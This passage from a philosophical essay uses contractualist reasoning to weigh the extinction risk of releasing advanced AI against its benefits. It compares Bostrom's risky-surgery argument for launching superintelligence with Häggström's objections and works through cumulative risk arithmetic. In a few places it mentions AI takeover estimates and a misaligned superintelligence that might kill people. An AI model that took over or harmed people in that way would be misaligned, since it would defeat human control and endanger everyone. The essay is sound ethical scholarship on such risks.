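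Endörfer reports Yunmeng Cai's principle that if a practice could bring a similar benefit at a lower risk, people can reasonably reject it unless someone reduces the risk to that level. Under this principle, an AI company has to compare releasing its model with safer options, including delay, and not only with having no model at all. Some delays would mean losing much more than 20 days, because people who are dying may need what the model could do.

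### Scientific consensus and public support

Unlike the other two, Principle C applies to development as well as release, which is an advantage if a system could be dangerous inside the laboratory. It also covers far fewer models, because most are not superintelligent. The user could keep the models she has, and companies could presumably continue improving them short of superintelligence, though the statement doesn't define where superintelligence begins.

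C is a large improvement on A for the non-user, since the company no longer decides alone. She may also have many allies. In a reply to plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), Greg Colbourn shared a poll in which only 5 per cent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI without proof first. If public opinion changed, she could be in the minority and would then have to rely on the scientists.

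The woman born in 2050 has no vote in either case, but her complaint doesn't depend on having one. Voters in 2026 may favour a system whose dangers will appear only after they die, and their support would not help justify it to her.

The statement limits this danger by making both conditions necessary, so voters can't authorise a system that scientists consider dangerous. The later-born woman therefore depends mainly on what scientists mean by "safely". If they mean a risk of one in a million, she has little to fear. If they agree that the risk is 1 per cent and call that safe because the benefits are large, she loses 307 days in expectation, and the wording of C doesn't rule this out. Voters could also harm her by being too cautious. If they refused a safe system because it threatened their jobs, she would lose medicines and wealth that she could have had at hardly any risk.

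Scientists might never reach a consensus about something that nobody is allowed to build. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had the same difficulty, since only a nuclear explosion could test their calculations directly. AI researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but Häggström's doubts about testing suggest that they may learn little from these about a much more capable one. If so, C could become a permanent ban, and people who would have benefited from a system that was in fact safe could object. Their objection seems weak in the first few years but stronger after fifty, especially if by then the evidence of safety is good and only a few scientists still disagree.

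C can justify the wait on two grounds. Scientific agreement gives people who cannot check the evidence a reason to trust the estimate, and public support gives people some control over dangers to their own lives, which each of them has reason to want. But the complaints must still be compared, because a system that passes both tests may be one that the woman born in 2050 could reasonably reject. If so, building it would be wrong, however many people voted for it.

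### Thirty-five releases

A company that accepts a 2 per cent risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next. Häggström points out that the same limit would apply to its rivals' models, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. Aaronson's limit was for continued AI development as a whole, so his argument doesn't support applying it to each model separately.

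Contractualists have a particular reason to count the whole series of releases, because they assess what a principle permits everyone to do. A single release takes an average of 292 days from the non-user's life. If the principle permits 35 such releases, and any catastrophe would come when she has 40 years left, she loses about 20 years on average. The benefits also add up, but more slowly, because a new model mostly replaces one that could already do much of the same work. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

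*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the more radical conclusion that people must start refusing extinction risks now. It argues that if they may always put off refusing until later, someone will keep persuading them to take one more risk, and humanity will almost certainly die out. Extinction would be almost certain if the risks stayed the same size, but they might shrink. If the first release carries a 1 per cent risk and each later release carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2 per cent, however many releases there are. The argument therefore supports a limit on the total risk, but gives no reason to forbid a small risk within that limit.

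The figure of 49 per cent also holds only if the risks of the releases are independent, and they might not be. Before the Trinity test, the physicists were unsure whether any nuclear explosion could ignite the air. After Trinity didn't, a similar explosion carried hardly any risk of that kind. If all the uncertainty about AI concerned a single question, such as whether some method of controlling models works, 35 releases might be little more dangerous than one. But each new model can do things earlier ones couldn't, so a safe release in 2026 is weak evidence that a far more capable model in 2030 will be safe.

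A commenter on the post suggested another reason the risks might stop accumulating. Success with advanced AI might bring lasting safety, so nobody would need to take such a risk again. A developer could use this argument to defend one large gamble, but it would hardly justify a long series of commercial releases, none of which ends the danger.

The post allows an exception if AI lowers the total risk of extinction, which is close to Aaronson's reason for accepting 2 per cent. Suppose that other dangers give humanity a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, and that AI would halve this while adding its own 2 per cent. The total falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. If the other dangers pose only a 1 per cent risk, the same AI raises the total to about 2.5 per cent. The commenter thought that extinction from anything except advanced AI was vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future.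 If that is right, Aaronson's argument justifies very little risk. The post also makes an exception for avoiding a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by an oppressive world government. A contractualist can take this seriously, because a person could have a stronger complaint about a lifetime of terror than about an early death, but the force of this exception also depends on how likely that fate is.

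### "Others will build it anyway"

A limit on total risk does little good if each company has its own limit. If five companies each allow themselves a total risk of 2 per cent, the combined risk is nearly 10 per cent. They have to share one limit, but then a rival may use up whatever risk a more cautious company leaves unused.

Häggström says the likely reasons for the companies' behaviour include the belief that somebody else will do it anyway and the belief that humanity will be safer if their own company gets there first. He quotes Altman saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". He thinks these reasons don't excuse the companies, and compares those that act on them to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

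Contractualists can explain more exactly what is wrong with the excuse that rivals will release a model anyway. Any principle binds all developers alike, so a company that makes this excuse is predicting that its rivals will do something they are also forbidden to do, and they can predict the same of the company. If each could justify its release by pointing to the others, people would face the full danger from all of them, yet no developer would have wronged anyone. The non-user can reject a principle with that result.

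The belief in getting there first is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what to do when others really will break the rule. Suppose a rival is about to release a model with a 5 per cent risk. A more careful company could first release a model with a 2 per cent risk, which might persuade the rival to give up. If the rival is certain to give up, everyone's risk falls and nobody can reasonably object. If the rival goes ahead regardless, the total risk rises to about 7 per cent. The careful company lowers the total risk only if it has at least a 39 per cent chance of stopping the rival.

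The industry's history suggests that the chance is usually much lower. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity, that distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each newcomer joined the race without ending it. The same LessWrong commenter noted that a single laboratory can do little to pause AI worldwide unless it coordinates with the other capable developers. That may excuse a laboratory for failing to stop the race, but not for failing to try to coordinate.

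Together, these points suggest that the principle hardest to reject combines parts of B and C. It would let a developer release a model only if independent experts, not just the developer, have good evidence that the total risk from all such releases, including this one, gives nobody a stronger complaint than the strongest complaint against a safer course. It would allow most AI products and a very small extinction-level risk. At a 2 per cent risk, it would forbid releasing the model in the table, because the woman born in 2050 has a much stronger complaint against the release than the user has against a ban.

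### Risks that come to nothing

Most releases that break this principle will do no visible harm. On the view Kumar defended in *Risking and Wronging* (2015) and summarises in his later article on future generations, this does not excuse the developer, just as hitting nobody does not excuse a speeding driver. Kumar sees no sharp line between endangering people and harming them, because he thinks a harm that wrongs you is just an impermissible risk that has turned out badly.

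He also distinguished two kinds of personal reason in 2015, as Endörfer explains. One kind concerns what you would gain or lose if others were free to act in a certain way. The other concerns what it means for such conduct to be permitted at all, apart from its consequences. The non-user has a reason of the second kind against Principle A. Even if the company always chose a low limit and never made a mistake, she would still live with whatever danger it considered acceptable for her.

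The Trinity nuclear test is a useful test case for this view, because we now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. Steuwer's version of ex ante contractualism measures the chances that people really face, so it implies that nobody was in danger of dying that way and nobody had a complaint about it. Kumar measures risk by the evidence available when people act. If that evidence left a serious chance of ending all life, those who approved the test may have wronged everyone alive, including people who never heard of it. Kumar's version seems better suited to guiding a developer, who can act only on the evidence available at the time.

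Kumar's view has an odd result when the people put at risk never exist. Kumar says in a note that a policy that recklessly endangered people in the further future was still wrong if nobody ends up living then, although it wronged none of them. For example, if a company releases a model that might kill people in 2150, but an unrelated disaster wipes out humanity in 2100, the release was wrong even though there is nobody in 2150 for it to have wronged. If people are alive in 2150, then on Kumar's view the company has wronged them even if the model never harms them.

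## Bostrom's risky surgery: people who would die without advanced AI

None of the three women compared so far would die without the new model, but a patient with an incurable cancer might, if a more capable system could find a cure in time. Her complaint against delay is much more serious than that of a user who loses the equivalent of a year. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting large risks for the sake of people like her.

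Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient may live for several months, with a slowly growing risk of sudden death. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

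### The arithmetic of the operation

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. If they never launch it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

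This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. In a second version, a successful launch raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, and the limit falls to 33 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 67 per cent. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, Bostrom has in effect called 1,200 to 1,400 years "quite a conservative lower bound". Neither his paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that such lives are possible.

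His later models calculate when to launch. They assume that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year of other causes. We can apply his formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk a year, we should launch immediately. Waiting a year would lower the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, and launching would have saved about half of them. If research removes 5 per cent a year, we should wait almost nine years and launch at a risk of 32 per cent. If it removes 50 per cent a year, we should wait about four years, by which time the risk is around 3 per cent.

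Other refinements change the best date without changing the general result. Caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, and so does valuing each extra year less than the one before. A large improvement in the quality of life favours hurrying, as does giving priority to the worst off, because old and sick people have little time left. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore often finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that is, to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

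Bostrom's analysis considers only people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. He also says that it doesn't by itself support any policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects. When readers criticised the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not endorse its focus on existing people as the correct view overall, but thought it might be part of a more plausible one.

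### What the average conceals

The model's 40 remaining years are an average. Some people have more years to lose and others fewer, and averaging lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Suppose again that a successful launch gives everyone 20 extra years. Someone with 5 years left can accept a risk of up to 80 per cent, but a child with 80 years left can accept only 20 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the average person's expectation rises from 40 years to 42, while the child's falls from 80 to 70. Under the individualist restriction, other people's extra years cannot compensate for the ten the child loses.

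Pooling matters much less to the choice between launching now and never launching, because 1,400 years of life are at stake. Even the child can expect to gain at any risk below 94 per cent. A contractualist who judges by prospects and accepts Bostrom's figures will therefore find that a launch would not shorten any living person's expected lifespan, even at a risk of 90 per cent.

She can question the figures. Suppose a superintelligence that spares us has only a 1 per cent chance of giving us 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves our lifespans unchanged. The highest risk the child can accept then falls from 94 to 14 per cent.

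She can also question whether years are the right measure. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this by counting each additional year for somewhat less, using a typical value from health economics. Applying that value to the average lifespans in his simplest model lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent. The same value implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years, which many people would surely refuse. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects most to find the question absurd rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey, but people's reluctance about the coin toss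 suggests that he is at least partly right.

The average also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replied in the exchange *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom)* that the model shows only when life expectancy increases, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

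Contractualists can't condemn the plan by judging outcomes alone. Each victim would lose about 40 years, while each survivor would lose 1,360 if we rejected the plan. If only the number of years lost mattered, the survivors would have the stronger complaints. To avoid this, contractualists have to give weight to how badly off a person ends up, since someone who dies at 30 has a much worse life than someone who dies at 70 instead of at 1,430.

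### One patient and one healthy woman

We can restate Bostrom's argument without averages or thousand-year lives. A 50-year-old patient will die this year if developers wait. If they release a new system now, she has a 50 per cent chance of living another 30 years, after allowing for the risk that the system kills everyone. A healthy 20-year-old woman would live to 90 without the release. She gains nothing from it and faces a risk p that it kills her soon afterwards.

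The patient's expected loss from delay is 0.5 × 30 = 15 years, and the healthy woman's expected loss from release is 70p years. These are equal when p is 15/70, or about 21 per cent. If p is lower, the patient has the stronger complaint, even if the system could save no one else.

This limit is close to some current estimates. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A takeover need not kill everyone, and Bostrom also thinks that some or all people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. If a takeover had a 40 per cent chance of causing extinction, Christiano's estimate would imply a 20 per cent risk of death, just below the point at which the two complaints balance.

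But 21 per cent is probably too high a limit, because the surgery analogy leaves out who bears the risk. A heart patient risks her own life to save it, whereas launching advanced AI is like an operation that could also kill a healthy woman who doesn't need it. Like the pedestrian on the ambulance driver's dangerous route, the healthy woman has reason to want control over what others do to her. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that the heart patient presumably makes the final decision herself, and that we can study the costs and benefits of an AI launch without settling who should decide. That defends his calculations, but the healthy woman would still bear the risk of an operation she doesn't need.

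If we judge by outcomes and discount unlikely harms, the answer depends on why the patient's chance is only 50 per cent. If nobody knows whether the system will find a cure, all patients share the same uncertainty and the limit is again about 21 per cent. But suppose the system will find a treatment unless it kills everyone, and the treatment works independently for half of many thousands of patients. If there is no catastrophe, somebody will almost certainly gain 30 years. That person's complaint against delay is 30 × (1 − p), which equals 70p when p is 30 per cent. Judging by outcomes is more permissive here because the patients share the danger but benefit independently.

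If we don't discount complaints by the probability of harm, the healthy woman's complaint is the loss of 70 years of life and the patient's is the loss of 30, so releasing the AI is wrong even if the risk of extinction is one in a million.

### A child with as much to lose

The undiscounted comparison changes if the patient is a child of 5 who would live to 75 if cured. She would lose 70 years through delay, as much as the healthy woman would lose in a catastrophe, so their complaints are equal. If we break the tie by saving the greater number, the release is still wrong at any risk above zero, because the billions who might die in a catastrophe outnumber the sick children. Making the patient younger would not change this, because some healthy infants have at least as much to lose as any sick infant.

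If we judge by prospects, the child's chance of a cure is worth 35 years, and her complaint equals the healthy woman's when the woman faces a 50 per cent risk of death. That seems a large risk to impose for one child's chance of recovery, so the difference between endangering someone and failing to save someone matters even more. Few people would let a doctor give a healthy woman a 40 per cent chance of death to give a sick child an even chance of life.

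Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because of being younger. A contractualist who measures losses can agree, because either person would lose the same 20 years without it.

It is harder to say whether an 80-year-old who might live to 110 has as strong a complaint as the patient of 50. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person gains little from living much beyond 70, which would greatly weaken old people's complaints against delay. He rejects the view because people who hold it may be thinking of illness and loneliness rather than age itself. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent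 health. The study shows that old people value their lives, which is reason enough to take their complaints seriously. But it doesn't show that losing the years from 80 to 110 is as bad as losing those from 20 to 50, so a contractualist could still think the younger person would be left much worse off.

### People who inherit the cure

In Bostrom's model, any catastrophe happens at the launch, so it kills nobody born later. People who are never born have at most a weak claim against it. If the launch succeeds, people born afterwards benefit from its cures. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy objects that extinction, unlike ordinary death, prevents any more people from being born. Bostrom answers that his paper asks what would be best for people alive today. A contractualist who denies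 that the unborn have claims to exist can accept this answer, provided the danger comes immediately.

This reasoning doesn't work for a danger that comes later. Suppose a system released in 2026 has probability p of killing everyone in 2056. A woman born in 2050 would then die at 6 instead of 90, losing 84 years. If she survives, the system's medicine gives her 10 extra years. Compared with never building the system, her expected loss is 84p − 10(1 − p) years, which reaches the patient's 15 years when p is about 27 per cent. On this comparison she can accept more risk than the healthy woman of 20, because she gains something from the system.

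But developers could also wait ten years. The woman born in 2050 would still inherit the cures, since they would arrive long before her birth. Unlike the patient of 2026, who needs the system now, she gains nothing from haste. The 10 extra years therefore don't affect the comparison, and her complaint against immediate release is 84 years multiplied by however much the delay would lower the risk. Her complaint is stronger than the patient's if the delay lowers the risk by more than 18 percentage points.

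Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that any catastrophe would come in 2056 whether or not developers wait. Ten years of research would lower a 30 per cent risk to about 10 per cent. That reduction is worth 16 years to the woman born in 2050, which is enough to justify the delay. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the same research would lower it to 7 per cent, which is worth only 11 years to her, and the patient's complaint against delay would be stronger than hers. This comparison relies on Kumar's view that the later-born woman may object from her standpoint, and it again leaves out the difference between endangering people and failing to save them.

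Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds a similar conflict between the living and humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thinks selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Bostrom explains that in Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage fall in AI risk has slowed to match the yearly risk to humanity from other dangers, which doesn't include ordinary deaths from old age and cancer. The woman born in 2050 is in much the same position, because a cancer that kills someone in 2030 doesn't shorten her life.

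The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends people who would bear the costs of delay. It argues that almost nobody would accept devastating costs over the coming decades on the basis of enormous calculated benefits over the next billion years, since we can't predict effects that far ahead. The patient can fairly give this answer to someone who would let her die for the sake of trillions of possible descendants. It is a much weaker answer to the woman born in 2050, who could die within the lifetime of many people now living.

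### Curing the patient without the gamble

The patient's complaint also depends on what else could save her. Suppose developers could use a less dangerous AI system, built only for medical research, that gave her a 30 per cent chance of the same 30 years. Holding back the superintelligence would then reduce her chance by only 20 percentage points, an average loss of 6 years. Assuming the medical system is safe, her complaint would outweigh the healthy woman's only if the superintelligence's risk of killing everyone were below about 9 per cent.

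Bostrom agrees that medical progress would make a longer wait worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Most people could still expect to be alive, and they would face less danger of dying during that wait than they now face in 10 years. He thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need trials and time to spread. One commenter objected that he examines what such a breakthrough would change without estimating how likely it is over the next 20 to 40 years. This is a serious gap for a contractualist, because developers can't claim that a patient needs the gamble until they have considered safer ways to save her.

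Safer alternatives may fail, however, so they do not justify delaying forever. Bostrom worries that people who are neither old nor sick could always control the decision, and that each generation could find its own reasons to postpone the launch. Later-born people would also have a complaint against this. The woman born in 2050 will probably become a patient herself, and a principle that allowed endless postponement would leave her without a cure in 2130.

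Contractualists can avoid this by asking what each additional period of delay achieves. Suppose that a finished system carries a 30 per cent risk, that a year of testing would lower it to 5 per cent, and that nine more years would lower it to 1 per cent. The first year of testing gives the healthy woman of 20 an extra 17.5 expected years of life, so she has a stronger complaint than a patient who would lose 15 expected years by dying during the pause. The next nine years give her only 2.8 more, so a patient who would die in the fifth year can reject the longer pause. This supports Bostrom's brief pause before deployment without adding up years across different people. The healthy woman would still face a 5 per cent risk that she never agreed to, and she may reasonably object to that even though the patient has more to lose.

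### What people want and who may decide

Häggström is most angry that Bostrom considers only existing people. He calls this restriction a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. He also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. When a commenter made the same accusation, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper that way, but he defended working out the implications of one view at a time. That defence is reasonable for the models, which state their assumptions, but less convincing for the surgery analogy, which the abstract presents without any such condition.

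Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but not most of their preferences. Bostrom does consider concern for family, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since old people want their grandchildren to be safe and young people want their parents to live. That argument covers only people alive now, and Häggström also cares about future generations. A contractualist can count such concerns as personal reasons, for example when a mother's plans centre on the grandchildren she hopes to have.

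Even the patient may have more at stake than in surgery, because releasing advanced AI could also kill her children. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of personal death and extinction affect people's patience, observes that people who aren't purely selfish can partly offset their own mortality, but not extinction, by having children. A patient who dies because developers wait may leave a daughter who lives another 60 years, but the daughter dies too if the release kills everyone. A patient who cares about her daughter's survival would value the operation at less than 15 years, and might refuse it.

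Others in her condition would accept it. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and regards overriding people's preferences to lengthen their lives as a kind of paternalism. He again asks for collective consent, this time from a solid majority of the world's population. But most of the voters would be healthy, and if they chose to wait for a small gain in safety, the patient could still object that they had put that gain above her life. The woman born in 2050 could object if they chose to go ahead, because ten more years of research would have reduced the danger she had to face.
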